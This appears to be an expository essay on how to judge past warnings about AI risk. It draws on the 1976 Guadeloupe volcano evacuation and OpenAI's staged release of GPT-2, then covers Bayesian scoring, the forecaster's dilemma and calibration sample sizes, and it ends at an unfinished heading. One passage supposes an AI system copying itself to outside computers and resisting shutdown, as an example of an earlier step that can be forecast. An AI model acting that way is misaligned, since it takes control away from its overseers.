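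A developer's public statements should also fit the evidence. A developer that cannot rule out a harm has good reason to tell the public that it has added safeguards while it continues testing, but it would need stronger evidence to announce that a model can help a novice make a biological weapon. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI made that claim in its own document. OpenAI's label is easier to misunderstand, because someone who hears only that ChatGPT agent has "High capability" in biology will probably think that OpenAI had found the dangerous ability, when it had only decided to act as though the model had it.

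## How can a past warning be assessed on what was known then?

The cost-loss rule requires a probability, so someone judging an old warning has to estimate how likely the harm looked when the warning was issued, without letting the outcome influence the estimate. The following six steps make this easier.

1. Fix the date on which the developer gave the warning or took the precaution. A later decision, such as holding a model back for another three months, needs its own date and its own assessment.
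2. Gather the evidence that existed on that date, including any unpublished tests, and remove everything later. A mistaken report stays in if people believed it at the time.
3. Hide the outcome from the people who will rate the evidence. If they are bound to recognise the case, describe both possible endings to them in equal detail, since this helped the readers in Kneer and Skoczeń's flood experiments.
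4. Ask several experts, separately, how probable the harm was, and have each give a range as well as a best estimate.
5. Compare their answers with what the warning actually said.
6. Ask whether the action made sense at that probability, given its cost and the alternatives.

Volcanologists have carried out most of these steps for an evacuation that many people came to regard as a false alarm.

### Guadeloupe, 1976

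La Soufrière, a volcano on the Caribbean island of Guadeloupe, normally produces about 15 small earthquakes a month. In March 1976 it produced 607. On 8 July it exploded, ash darkened the sky for 20 minutes, and about 25,000 people fled without waiting for an order. Almost all of them were back home two weeks later.

This was a steam explosion, which happens when water inside a volcano overheats. Scientists disagreed about whether magma (molten rock) was also rising, which could lead to a far worse eruption. In 1902 Mount Pelée, on nearby Martinique, had killed about 28,000 people. Haroun Tazieff, who ran the volcano observatories of a Paris research institute, told officials in July that no magma was involved and that an eruption like Pelée's was extremely unlikely. He then left for Ecuador. On 10 August John Tomblin, a volcanologist from Trinidad, put the chance that magma was present at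 25%, and the chance of a large eruption if it was present at 50%. Together these give a 12.5% chance of a large eruption.

Two days later, scientists who had examined new ash reported that 40% of it was "fresh glass", which forms when magma cools quickly. On 15 August Tomblin and two colleagues told officials that the process was irreversible and that people had to leave. The prefect, who represented the French government on the island, ordered more than 70,000 people out, and by nine that evening all but about 2,000 had gone. The next day he put the chance that nothing would happen at one in 10,000.

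Tazieff came back at the end of the month and contradicted his colleagues. On 30 August an explosion injured him at the summit, but the next day he still said people could safely return to work during daylight hours. In October his institute dismissed him as head of its observatories.

La Soufrière exploded 26 times between July 1976 and March 1977, but no magmatic eruption followed and nobody died. The evacuation lasted four to six months and cost about $342 million at the time, not counting uninsured belongings and livestock. Many people still think officials exaggerated the risk for political reasons, according to Komorowski, Hincks and colleagues (2015) in *Improving crisis decision-making at times of uncertain volcanic unrest (Guadeloupe, 1976)*.

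The report of fresh glass was a mistake. In September the Los Alamos National Laboratory found none in ash from the July explosion, and scientists found none in the October ash either. They later traced the August glass to rock left by an eruption in about 1530.

### How volcanologists rebuilt the odds

*Retrospective analysis of uncertain eruption precursors at La Soufrière volcano, Guadeloupe, 1975–77* (Hincks, Komorowski and colleagues, 2014) uses a Bayesian network to estimate how likely an eruption looked at the time. A Bayesian network is a diagram of conditions that affect one another, with a table of probabilities for each. This one includes ten conditions that people could observe in 1976, such as earthquakes, gas and fresh volcanic glass, and others that they could not, such as whether magma was rising. Given the observations for a particular day, the network calculates how likely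 each hidden condition was, and from that how likely an eruption was within three months.

The records from 1976 were too sparse to estimate the probabilities from, so seven volcanologists met in Bristol for two days in November 2007 and answered 62 questions. They discussed the questions as a group, then each separately gave a best estimate with low and high figures. The researchers combined the answers, giving every expert equal weight, and ran the network 10,000 times with values drawn from the combined ranges.

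*A Bayesian Belief Network for a retrospective analysis* records the group's answers to two questions about fresh glass. The group thought there was a 79% chance of finding it if magma was rising and a 16% chance if magma was not. So a report of fresh glass was about five times as likely if magma was rising. If Tomblin had used those figures to update his estimates, his 25% chance of magma would have become 62%, and his 12.5% chance of a large eruption would have become 31%. One mistaken laboratory report could therefore have more than doubled the apparent danger. This calculation treats magma being "present" and "rising" as the same thing, which is a simplification.

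For 31 August 1976, the network gave a probability of about 0.4 for a magmatic eruption or blast and 0.5 for no eruption. Hincks and colleagues conclude that the evidence did not clearly favour either outcome and that the decision to evacuate was rational and defensible.

However, the prefect ordered the evacuation 16 days before 31 August, so the network's earlier estimates are more relevant to judging his decision. The end-of-August peak was also partly due to the mistaken glass report, which was one of the network's inputs. On 9 July, a month before anyone reported fresh glass, the estimated probability of a magmatic eruption or blast was already about 0.3, and on 13 August it was only slightly lower. The prefect's decision rested partly on bad evidence, but he would have had good reason to evacuate without it.

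A rough calculation supports this. Suppose a violent eruption would have killed one in ten of the 73,600 people in the danger zone. If the probability of one was 30%, evacuating them would have saved about 2,200 lives on average, at about $155,000 per life, or less than $1 million in today's money. At Tomblin's original 12.5%, the cost per life would have been about $370,000, which is not obviously too much. The $342 million cost used here is partly hindsight, though, because on 15 August nobody knew how long people would have to stay away.

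The prefect's stated probability is much harder to defend than his decision. He put the chance that nothing would happen at one in 10,000, but the evidence did not come close to supporting that figure, and "no eruption" was the most likely single outcome in the network. Tazieff's prediction was closer to what happened, and he rightly objected to the glass report in October. But Hincks and colleagues find that the evidence was too uncertain to justify highly definite views. Someone judging by the outcome alone would be wrong both to praise Tazieff's confidence and to condemn the evacuation.

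Keeping people away until December was a separate decision. By mid-October little evidence of magma remained, and a scientist who had led the French team in September reported that a sudden major eruption had become less likely. In mid-November an international committee endorsed the August evacuation and recommended that people go home. The network's estimate stayed high until the end of November, so the delay was not clearly unreasonable, but the glass report could no longer help justify it.

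### How far can experts forget the outcome?

All seven experts could have known that no magmatic eruption had followed, and some knew the events of 1976 very well. One of the paper's authors had helped to monitor the volcano that year, and another had later run its observatory. The group found it impossible to return fully to the knowledge and attitudes of the time. Hincks and colleagues also suspect that a discussion of earthquake research published in 1979 influenced some answers.

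Breaking the problem into 62 questions gave some protection against hindsight. An expert estimating how often fresh glass turns up without rising magma is not directly judging whether the prefect was right, and can't easily tell how the estimate will affect the final figure. But some questions left more room for hindsight, because experts had to estimate the chance of an eruption under particular conditions that could not be observed directly.

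If knowing the outcome affected the experts, it probably made an eruption seem less likely to them, which would make the network's 0.4 too low. But Hincks and colleagues think some of the estimates, especially for a blast, may be too high because the exercise was small and rather hasty, and nobody can say which error was larger.

The experts also disagreed widely. Their combined range for the chance of finding fresh glass without rising magma ran from almost zero to 49%. On a question about instruments that measure ground tilt, they split into two groups, and the organiser noted that the combined estimate "doesn't reflect anyone's view". An average can hide such disagreement, so reviewers of an AI warning should publish each expert's answers as well as the average.

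### What OpenAI said about GPT-2

On 14 February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue almost any piece of writing. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), it said it would not release the full model because of "concerns about malicious applications of the technology". It feared people could use GPT-2 to write misleading news, impersonate others, fill social media with abusive or fake posts, and produce spam and phishing messages. It published a much smaller version and a technical paper, and promised to discuss its strategy again in six months. It also wrote that "we are not sure that it is the right decision today".

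News reports were less cautious. The next day, *AI text generator too dangerous to release, say creators* (Cockburn, 2019) reported in the *Independent* that OpenAI considered its software too dangerous to make public, and *Wired* used a similar headline. OpenAI's post does not contain the phrase "too dangerous". A fair assessment has to test what OpenAI wrote, which was that people could misuse the model and that the company was unsure what to do.

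OpenAI still bears some responsibility for the coverage. The Next Web quotes the researcher Matt Gardner complaining that journalists saw the large model's results before the announcement, while no researchers he knew of had been allowed to see the model.

The post's evidence was mainly GPT-2's scores on standard language tests and samples of its writing, such as a news story about a herd of English-speaking unicorns in the Andes. OpenAI admitted that it had picked the samples by hand. It said that about half of the model's attempts were reasonable on familiar topics such as Brexit, but that the model did badly on technical subjects and sometimes described fires burning under water. OpenAI had also retrained GPT-2 to write Amazon reviews with a chosen star rating. The post did not report any test of whether readers believed the model's text, or estimate how much the model would help a propagandist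 who could already pay people to write.

Shevlane's doctoral thesis, *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, draws on interviews with OpenAI staff about what happened before the announcement. A senior employee, whom Shevlane calls Cameron, recalled using GPT-2 in an airport to write fake news about Brexit and about the singer Miley Cyrus shoplifting. He was startled by how good it had become. Colleagues had told him not to release the model before the American elections of November 2018.

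Cameron and another employee also said withholding the model was partly symbolic. Cameron thought AI researchers needed to get used to holding back dangerous work before it mattered more. He had also noticed that Google was starting to talk about programs that could write long, realistic articles, and he wanted OpenAI to frame the debate first. These accounts suggest the worry was real but not the only motive. However, they are memories recorded after the announcement, so hindsight bias may have affected them too.

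### What critics said at the time

Zachary Lipton, a machine learning researcher, made the main objection within days, in a blog post that Zeus News reproduces. He called GPT-2 good but ordinary work that any of dozens of laboratories could be expected to match in a month or two, so he saw nothing to gain from withholding it. He agreed that programs that write realistic text pose some risk, and had thought so since 2015, when he trained one to write fake product reviews. But he regarded the announcement as a publicity stunt and a poor way to start a serious discussion. Anima Anandkumar, another researcher, accused OpenAI of using the danger as clickbait.

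A reader replied to Lipton that OpenAI had already answered his main point, but Lipton was not convinced. The company had said that other researchers could reproduce the model, and that it hoped only to limit how many did so at first and give people time to discuss the implications.

The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* responded to an open request to publish GPT-2 by questioning the widespread belief that access to AI is good in itself.

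Critics and defenders writing in February 2019 did not know how things would turn out, so hindsight could not bias their arguments. But they were not a random sample of experts, and many had strong views about whether researchers should publish everything. They also did not estimate the probability of harm when they argued about whether to release the model.

### Could anyone rate the warning blind today?

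An expert would probably recognise GPT-2 even if a reviewer disguised the case by removing the names and dates and describing a program that writes a convincing page about half of the time. An expert who didn't recognise it would still know that far better writing programs now exist and that more than a billion people use AI. Cameron noticed the problem within a couple of years, telling Shevlane that "we've all normalised GPT-2".

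A language model whose training data ends before the outcome should be able to rate a warning without hindsight, but this is little help with warnings about GPT-2. Unless somebody trained a new model on old text alone, the only models whose training data ends early enough would be about as capable as GPT-2 itself, which could not weigh evidence reliably.

The idea is more promising for recent warnings, but the model may still have information about the outcome. Developers often keep training a model on newer material after its official cutoff date. The documents a reviewer gives it can also contain later information. OpenAI's post about GPT-2 is dated 14 February 2019, but the page now includes a May update describing the next release, so a reviewer who chose sources by date would accidentally give the model later information. The reviewer should check every document for later additions.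 It would also help to ask the model about events shortly after its cutoff date, and to test whether it correctly guesses how the warning turned out more often than the evidence allows.

Even a model that passed these checks would reflect the opinions common in its training data, including the hype or scepticism of the period. Several copies of it would share the same errors, so they would not count as several experts. It would be simpler to record human experts' probability estimates on the day a developer gives a warning, so that nobody could later suspect the experts of hindsight.

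### How OpenAI released the model

OpenAI released GPT-2 in four steps over nine months. It began calling this a "staged release" only in May, according to MIT Technology Review, so the full plan was not in place when it gave the warning. The table shows the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, in the largest public version at each step.

| 2019 | Parameters | What OpenAI reported |
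|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | It feared misuse of the full model |
| May | 355 million | Many others could already train a model of this size |
| August | 774 million | More than five groups had reproduced GPT-2 |
| November | 1.5 billion (the full model) | It had seen no strong evidence of misuse |

In August OpenAI also described an experiment by researchers at Cornell University. In one group of readers, 72% judged articles written with GPT-2 to be credible, compared with 83% for real *New York Times* articles. A person had picked out some of the GPT-2 articles, as a propagandist might, so the result does not measure what the model could do alone. OpenAI said that findings like this made it more cautious, but it still released the larger model.

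By November the Cornell team had asked readers to rate the credibility of text from several versions of GPT-2. The full model's text averaged 6.91 out of 10, barely more than the 6.72 for the version already public. OpenAI said this small difference made it more willing to release the full model. Other researchers had shown that extremists could retrain GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism. OpenAI's own detector recognised about 95% of the full model's text, a rate the company thought was too low for the detector to be used alone.

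OpenAI had seen people discuss using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but had found no code, instructions or actual cases. It acknowledged that it could not be aware of every threat. Because the full model was not yet public, OpenAI had been watching how people used the smaller versions, the largest of which had been out for less than three months. The lack of observed misuse supported the decision to release the full model in November. It cannot show whether OpenAI was right to hold the model back in February, because nobody had that evidence then.

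### Was the GPT-2 warning reasonable?

The warning's wording was easy to defend, because OpenAI said that people could misuse the model, which was plainly true, and admitted its doubts. But OpenAI gave no probability to compare with experts' estimates, so whether the warning was reasonable depends mainly on the action OpenAI took with it.

Delaying the model's release had few downsides and was easy to reverse. Crootof (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence Research Needs Responsible Publication Norms*, points out that researchers can publish later but cannot take back what they have published. A small chance of serious harm can justify a few months' wait. Crootof also warns that anyone who follows this reasoning too strictly will never publish anything. Her article appeared in October 2019, before the full release, so it too was written without knowledge of what followed. She was not fully independent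 of OpenAI, which had thanked her for comments on a draft of its February post.

Lipton makes the best argument against the delay. If other laboratories could soon publish an equivalent model, holding GPT-2 back would prevent little of the harm, and the cost-loss rule would justify the delay only if the harm was much more likely. The delay also kept the model from many researchers who thought they were well placed to study its risks, and Crootof notes that secrecy tends to favour large institutions over small ones.

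Lipton was right that others could build the model, but he underestimated how many of them would choose to wait. Connor Leahy, whom Crootof describes as a "curious hacker", reproduced the full model and then decided against publishing it, and two research groups held back the large versions of a similar program. In August OpenAI said that nobody had yet publicly released a model of GPT-2's full size. Neither side could have known in February what others would do, so these events don't show who had the better argument then.

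OpenAI's weakest point was its testing. It already had all four versions of GPT-2 in February, so it could have asked readers to compare them before announcing anything. If the results had been like those in November, it would have known that the second-largest version was nearly as persuasive as the largest, and that holding back only the largest would achieve little. It could also have let a few outside researchers examine the full model before showing the results to journalists. OpenAI may have hurried because it worried that Google would publish first, but the tests would not have taken long.

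A short delay in releasing GPT-2 was reasonable on the evidence available in February 2019, though OpenAI had done too little to find out how much the delay would help. The claim that the model was "too dangerous to release" was not justified, but it came from headlines rather than from OpenAI.

### Marks of a well-founded warning

The Guadeloupe and GPT-2 cases suggest five things to look for in a warning. Most of them can be seen on the day the warning is given, and none depends on whether the harm occurs.

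| Mark | Guadeloupe, August 1976 | GPT-2, February 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence disclosed | Partly. Los Alamos reported on the ash only five weeks after the evacuation order | Partly. OpenAI published samples, scores and a small model, but no tests on readers |
| Alternatives considered | Yes. Officials first moved hospital patients, the elderly and nearby villages | Partly. OpenAI published a small version but did not offer the full model to outside researchers until May |
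| Proportionate action | Yes, at a probability of about 0.3 | Yes for a short delay, although the benefit was uncertain |
| Conditions for withdrawal stated | None among the official decisions that Hincks and colleagues list | Only a promise to discuss the matter in six months |
| Revision when evidence changed | Yes, but slowly. Officials reopened areas in stages from September | Yes, in three further releases |

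Disclosure matters most when one piece of evidence strongly influences a decision, as the glass did. Earthquakes were increasing fast, so officials could not sensibly wait for a second laboratory's results before moving people, but they could have sent it samples the same day. Similarly, a developer that relies heavily on one alarming test can add a safeguard at once and ask outsiders to repeat the test. If the details are too dangerous to publish, Crootof suggests that the developer can still say what its system can do and why it is keeping the rest secret, so that others can judge whether the danger is a pretext.

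Disclosing uncertainty may also help the developer later. Hincks and colleagues cite experiments in which people looking back on a forecast tended to blame its source less, and find it more credible, if it had given a range of probabilities instead of a single figure.

A developer can fake some of these marks, for example by publishing a long report that leaves out the worst results or by listing alternatives that it never seriously considered. Conditions for withdrawal are harder to fake because they commit the developer to an action that outsiders can check. In May OpenAI listed factors it was considering, such as how soon others would reproduce the model and whether anyone was misusing it, but did not say what result would lead it to release the full version.

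OpenAI could have said in February 2019 that it would publish the full GPT-2 model once another group published one of the same quality, or once tests showed that readers found its text at most 5% more credible than text from a version already public. In November, the full model's text scored 6.91 for credibility and the largest public version's scored 6.72. The difference is less than 3%, so the second condition would have been met.

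## How much does a single event or non-event show?

People who have assessed an old warning on the evidence available at the time can also consider the outcome, because it is evidence about whether the stated probability was right. The strength of that evidence depends on the stated probability and on what other people were predicting instead.

### A warner and a sceptic

Suppose a warner gives a harm a 10% chance of happening this year, and a sceptic gives it 1%. The *likelihood ratio* measures how much more probable an observation is under one hypothesis than under another. If the harm doesn't happen, a result to which the sceptic gave a 99% chance and the warner 90%, the ratio is 0.99 divided by 0.90, or 1.1 to one in the sceptic's favour. If the harm happens, the ratio is 0.10 divided by 0.01, or ten to one in the warner's favour.

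Observers can update their views by multiplying this ratio by the odds they gave beforehand. Someone who had thought the two figures equally likely to be right would give the sceptic's figure a 52% chance after a quiet year, or the warner's figure a 91% chance after the harm. But someone who had thought the sceptic's figure 20 times as likely to be right would still favour it by two to one after the harm.

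| Warner says | Sceptic says | If the harm doesn't happen | If the harm happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 1.1 to one for the sceptic | 10 to one for the warner |
| 30% | 2% | 1.4 to one for the sceptic | 15 to one for the warner |
| 90% | 10% | 9 to one for the sceptic | 9 to one for the warner |

*Bayes Factors* (Kass and Raftery, 1995) gives a rough scale for such ratios, based on one by the statistician Harold Jeffreys. A ratio below 3.2 is "not worth more than a bare mention", one from 3.2 to 10 is substantial evidence, and one from 10 to 100 is strong evidence. On this scale, a single quiet year is substantial evidence against the 90% warning and hardly worth mentioning against the other two.

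A more extreme sceptic would not change this much. Even if the sceptic had called the harm impossible, a year without it would favour that view over a 10% warning by only 1/0.90, or 1.11 to one. However sceptical the rival forecast, one non-event can favour it by 3.2 to one only if the warner gave the harm a probability of at least 69%.

The lack of a large eruption in Guadeloupe is only weak evidence against Tomblin's forecast of 12.5%, because that outcome was just 1.13 times as likely under a sceptic's forecast of 1%. If the prefect's one in 10,000 chance of nothing happening meant that a large eruption was almost certain, the outcome is strong evidence against the prefect's forecast, because it was 8,750 times as likely under Tomblin's.

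### Two ways to score a forecast

Forecasters who are scored regularly usually get a Brier score or a logarithmic score. For an event that either happens or doesn't, the Brier score is (*p* − *x*)², where *p* is the stated probability and *x* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The logarithmic score is −ln *q*, where *q* is the probability the forecaster gave to whatever actually happened. Lower is better on both. (The forecasting tournament run by Chang and colleagues added the squared errors for "yes" and "no", which doubles the Brier score.)

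| Stated chance of harm | Brier, no harm | Brier, harm | Logarithmic, no harm | Logarithmic, harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.0001 | 0.980 | 0.010 | 4.605 |
| 2% | 0.0004 | 0.960 | 0.020 | 3.912 |
| 10% | 0.010 | 0.810 | 0.105 | 2.303 |
| 30% | 0.090 | 0.490 | 0.357 | 1.204 |
| 90% | 0.810 | 0.010 | 2.303 | 0.105 |

The difference between two forecasts' logarithmic scores is the logarithm of their likelihood ratio. After a quiet year, the scores for forecasts of 10% and 1% differ by 0.095, the natural logarithm of 1.1. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, credit this connection to the statistician I. J. Good, who called the logarithm of the ratio the "weight of evidence".

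Both scores are *strictly proper*, which means forecasters get the best score on average only by stating what they believe. A forecaster who believes the chance is 10% and says so can expect a Brier score of 0.09 (a tenth of 0.81 plus nine tenths of 0.01). Saying 0% would worsen the expected score to 0.10, and saying 30% would worsen it to 0.13.

The Brier and logarithmic scores treat mistakes about rare events differently. In an example from *The problem with the Brier score*, the true chance is 10%, one forecaster says 0% and another says 25%. The forecaster who said 0% gets the better expected Brier score, 0.100 against 0.113, where lower is better. *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (2021) gives the general rule that, for any true probability below one half, a forecast of zero has a better expected Brier score than any forecast more than twice the true probability.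 The logarithmic score gives an infinite penalty to a forecast of 0% if the event happens, so it may be the better choice when overconfidence could lead to deaths.

*Who has the best probabilities?* (MacKay, 2025) describes a way of paying an earthquake forecaster that encourages honesty. The forecaster gives up a share of the normal payment equal to the stated probability, and pays a large extra penalty if an earthquake happens. Raising the forecast from one in a million to one in ten costs a tenth of the normal payment, but reduces the penalty for an earthquake from 13.8 times the normal payment to 2.3 times. If AI developers' reputations worked like this, a developer would lose a little for each warning about an unlikely harm that didn't happen, and a great deal if a disaster it had called nearly impossible did happen.

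### Skill or luck?

One score cannot show whether a forecaster was skilful or lucky. Both companies that gave a 10% chance of a blackout get a Brier score of 0.01 after a year without one, although only one of them had tested its model. The better forecaster can also get the worse score. If the true chance is 10%, someone who says 1% will still get a better score nine times in ten than someone who says 10%.

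MacKay divides the Brier score into a part that nobody can avoid, a part due to luck and a part due to skill. Suppose an event has a 50% chance. A forecaster who says so scores 0.25 whatever happens. One who mistakenly says 60% scores 0.16 if the event happens and 0.36 if it doesn't, which averages 0.26. The mistake adds only 0.01 on average, while luck moves the score by 0.1 in either direction, so the worse forecaster has an even chance of getting the better (lower) score on a single question.

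MacKay won a tournament in which mathematicians at the University of York predicted the 64 matches of the 2010 football World Cup. The margin was 0.002 over a head of department who had used only bookmakers' odds. MacKay thinks a margin of about 0.02 would have been convincing, and attributes the win to luck.

### Before the period has ended

A warning can come true on any day of the period it covers, but we can only say it didn't come true once the period ends. If the event hasn't happened partway through, that is weaker evidence against the warning than if the whole period had passed without it.

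Suppose someone warns that a harm has a 30% chance of happening within three years. If the risk is the same each year, the chance of getting through any one year without the harm is the cube root of 0.70, or about 89%. For a sceptic who puts the three-year risk at 2%, the same calculation gives 99.3%. One year without the harm therefore favours the sceptic by 1.12 to one. The ratio rises to 1.25 after two such years and to 1.4 after three.

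The warner's forecast should also change as time passes. After a year without harm, the original warning implies a 21% chance of harm in the remaining two years. If the warner instead repeats the forecast of a 30% chance within three years, judges should record it separately as a new warning with a later deadline.

People who warn about AI often expect the danger to grow as models improve. A warner might expect a 3% chance of harm in the first year, 8% in the second if the first is quiet, and 22% in the third if the first two are. The risk over the three years is still about 30%, but a quiet first year now favours the sceptic by only 1.02 to one. Warners then have an easy excuse, because they can always say afterwards that they expected most of the danger later. Giving a separate figure for each year in advance would prevent this.

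### Judging forecasters only after a disaster

People tend to examine forecasts after something terrible has happened. Economists who had predicted the financial crisis of 2007 and 2008, for example, gained a reputation for superior foresight afterwards. Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) give this example in *Forecaster's Dilemma*, along with the prosecution of the scientists in L'Aquila. If people check forecasts only after disasters, always predicting disaster becomes a good strategy, and honest forecasters look incompetent. Lerch and colleagues call this the *forecaster's dilemma*.

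Suppose 100 cities each have a 10% chance of a blackout this year, and ten of them have one. A careful forecaster gives every city 10%, an alarmist gives every city 90%, and a denier gives every city 0%. The table shows how their average Brier scores depend on which cities people look at.

| Forecaster | All 100 cities | Only the 10 with blackouts | Only the 90 without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful (10%) | **0.09** | 0.81 | 0.01 |
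| Alarmist (90%) | 0.73 | **0.01** | 0.81 |
| Denier (0%) | 0.10 | 1.00 | **0.00** |

The careful forecaster has the best score across all the cities, but the alarmist scores much better among those that lost power. Looking only at those cities hides the 90 false alarms. It also removes the incentive to forecast honestly, because a forecast of 100% always gets the best score for a city that had a blackout.

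Lerch and colleagues found the same effect in a simulation with 10,000 random outcomes. They compared the best possible forecast with an "extremist" one that was always 2.5 units higher. Across all outcomes, the best forecast was off by 0.64 on average and the extremist forecast by 2.51. Among the highest 5% of outcomes, the extremist forecast did better, with an average error of 1.16 compared with 1.35 for the best forecast. Those outcomes were so high partly by chance, which even the best forecast could not account for. The problem disappears when events are easy to predict, but AI disasters are hard to predict.

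The choice of cases can also change which weather model looks best. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (Biegert, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared three AI models with a leading physics-based model on the record-breaking heat, cold and wind of 2022. The physics-based model generally did best when only the records that occurred were scored. But it had predicted about one and a half times as many heat records as occurred, and about 65% of those predictions were false alarms. On a score that counted false alarms, it did considerably worse than the AI models at longer range. That score has its own bias, because it can penalise a false alarm three times as heavily as a comparable miss.

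A person who becomes famous for predicting one disaster may be the luckiest of many who made predictions. In *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, Aldous (2019) simulated contests with many forecasters and about 100 questions each. Even with that many questions, the winner was less likely to be one of the best forecasters than intuition suggests.

### Grouping by forecast

The remedy is to group forecasts by the probability they gave, not by what happened. Suppose a forecaster knows more about the 100 cities and gives 80 of them a 5% chance of a blackout and the other 20 a 30% chance. Blackouts hit four of the 80 and six of the 20, matching the forecast rates. But grouping the cities by outcome makes these accurate forecasts look wrong. The average forecast was 20% for the cities that lost power, which looks far too low, and 9% for the others, which looks too high.

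*Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (Tichy, 2023) uses supermarket sales to explain how selecting cases by their outcome can make sound forecasts look too high. Nobody forecasts negative sales, so a shop that checks only the items nobody bought will find that every forecast was too high or exactly right. Similarly, anyone who collects only warnings that didn't come true will find that every probability above zero was too high.

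Jones's list of failed promises includes Bill Gates's prediction about spam because it failed, so the list can't show how often such predictions fail. A fairer critic would choose the warnings before checking whether they came true, for example by taking every warning AI companies published in 2024 that gave a chance of about 10%. The critic would then count how many came true, including any that weakened the critic's argument. Defenders of the companies should follow the same rule, and not just list the dangers that developers correctly foresaw.

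### Warnings of extinction

Nobody can apply this remedy fully to warnings of human extinction, because nobody would be left to record a warning that came true. If people are still scoring forecasts when Hubinger's decade ends in September 2036, they will record a non-event whatever the true risk was. In any record that survivors can keep, whoever said 0% will get the best score, even under a scoring rule that normally rewards honest forecasts.

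Survival is still evidence, though some people might object that survivors were bound to observe it. A soldier who has crossed a field a hundred times without setting off a mine has good reason to think the field is not mined, even though a dead soldier could not have drawn any conclusion. But ten safe years are more like one safe crossing of a field where one path in ten is deadly. They would favour a sceptic who put the ten-year risk at 1% over a warner who put it at 10% by only 1.1 to one, and a single safe year would favour the sceptic by only 1.01 to one.

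Hubinger's "above 10%" could also mean a much higher figure. If the estimate was 50%, ten safe years would count against it, because they would be about twice as likely if the risk were small. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) says that inside a laboratory, 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty. If it means that the risk is equally likely to be 20% per decade or zero, ten safe years should lower the estimate for the next decade from 10% to about 9%.

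Axios also quotes Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". That could include disasters that many people survive, and the survivors might be able to record that it had happened, if they could agree on what counts as that bad.

People can test some of the reasoning behind an extinction warning before the period it covers ends. According to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), Hubinger also wrote that Anthropic has no plan yet to solve alignment for superintelligence and is not clearly on track to get one. Outside experts could examine that claim now, if Anthropic showed them its research plans.

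Warners and sceptics could also forecast earlier steps on the way to catastrophe, such as an AI system copying itself to outside computers and resisting attempts to shut it down. Suppose a warner gives this a 60% chance of happening within two years and a sceptic gives it 10%. If it happens, the result favours the warner by six to one, and if it doesn't, the result favours the sceptic by 2.25 to one. Either result would be stronger evidence than ten years of human survival, although neither would show how likely such a system is to go on to kill everyone.

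## How many resolved warnings are needed to assess calibration?

One year without harm is weak evidence against a 10% warning, but many such warnings without harm can together be strong evidence. If a developer gave a 10% chance of harm on 100 separate occasions and none followed, few people would still believe the 10% figure. The number of warnings needed to judge this fairly depends on the stated probabilities, the size of the error people want to detect, and how independent the occasions were.

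### Runs of non-events

Suppose a developer gives several independent warnings, each estimating a 10% chance of harm, and the estimates are correct. The chance that no harm occurs is 90% for one warning, 81% for two, and 5.2% for 28. By convention, statisticians reject a hypothesis if it gave less than a 5% chance to a result at least as extreme as the one they saw. A 29th warning without harm lowers the chance to 4.7%, so they would then reject the 10% estimate.

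The table gives the run length needed for other probabilities. The last column shows how often a run of that length would occur if the developer overstated every risk fivefold, so that a stated 10% was really 2%.

| Stated chance of harm | Non-events in a row needed to reject it | Chance of that run if the true risk is a fifth of the stated one |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 55% |
| 5% | 59 | 55% |
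| 10% | 29 | 56% |
| 20% | 14 | 56% |
| 30% | 9 | 57% |
| 50% | 5 | 59% |

Even when a developer exaggerates this much, none of the harms it warns about occur only a little more than half the time. The rest of the time, at least one harm occurs and this simple test does not detect the exaggeration.

The run also has to start with the developer's first warning. A perfectly calibrated developer that issues 100 independent warnings at 10% each has about a 35% chance of producing a run of 29 non-events, so a critic who searches the record for such a run will often find one. A developer that issued one warning every three months would need more than seven years to accumulate 29.

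### The chance of catching an exaggerator

The *power* of a test is the probability that it rejects a stated figure when another specific figure is true. The test with 29 warnings has a power of only 56% when the true risk is 2%. Researchers usually want at least 80%. They can reach that with a test that still rejects the stated figure if a few harms occur, but they then need more warnings.

Doctors face the same problem in early cancer trials, where they compare the share of patients who respond to a new drug with a known rate, as *Optimizing One-Sample Tests for Proportions in Single- and Two-Stage Oncology Trials* describes. If *p*₀ is the stated probability and *p*₁ the true one, the number of warnings needed is approximately

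*n* ≈ [(1.645√(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)) + 0.84√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁))) / (*p*₀ − *p*₁)]²

The 1.645 comes from a one-sided test for exaggeration at the 5% level, and the 0.84 comes from requiring 80% power. If the stated probability is 10% and the true probability is 2%, the two square roots are 0.30 and 0.14, so the numerator is about 0.61. Dividing by the difference in probabilities, 0.08, and squaring gives about 58, so roughly 60 warnings are needed.

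The formula uses a bell curve to approximate the distribution of the number of harms, which is doubtful when the expected number is one or two. Using the binomial distribution to calculate the exact chance of each possible number of harms avoids this approximation.

| Stated | True | Warnings needed (formula) | Smallest exact number | Reject the stated figure if | Exact power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
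| 10% | 2% | About 60 | 61 | At most 2 harms occur | 88% |
| 30% | 10% | About 25 | 28 | At most 4 harms occur | 86% |
| 10% | 5% | About 180 | 179 | At most 11 harms occur | 81% |

The formula works well here, but exact power can fall as warnings are added. A test of 30% against 10% has 86% power with 28 warnings but only 79% with 32. The critic can still allow no more than four harms, because allowing five would raise the chance of wrongly rejecting an accurate 30% to 5.1%, and a fifth harm is more likely with four extra warnings. Howman (2013), in *A discussion of an issue relating to sample sizes*, attributes this "somewhat erratic behaviour" in clinical trials to doctors being able to count only whole patients. A reviewer of warnings should therefore calculate the exact figures for the number of warnings available, and fix the cut-off before looking at the outcomes.

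The number of warnings needed depends most on the size of the exaggeration. Detecting a developer that overstates risks twofold takes three times as many warnings as detecting one that overstates them fivefold. At four warnings a year, that means about 45 years rather than 15. By the end of either period the developer would be building very different systems, so the accuracy of its early warnings might be poor evidence of the accuracy of its later ones.

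### A record of eight warnings

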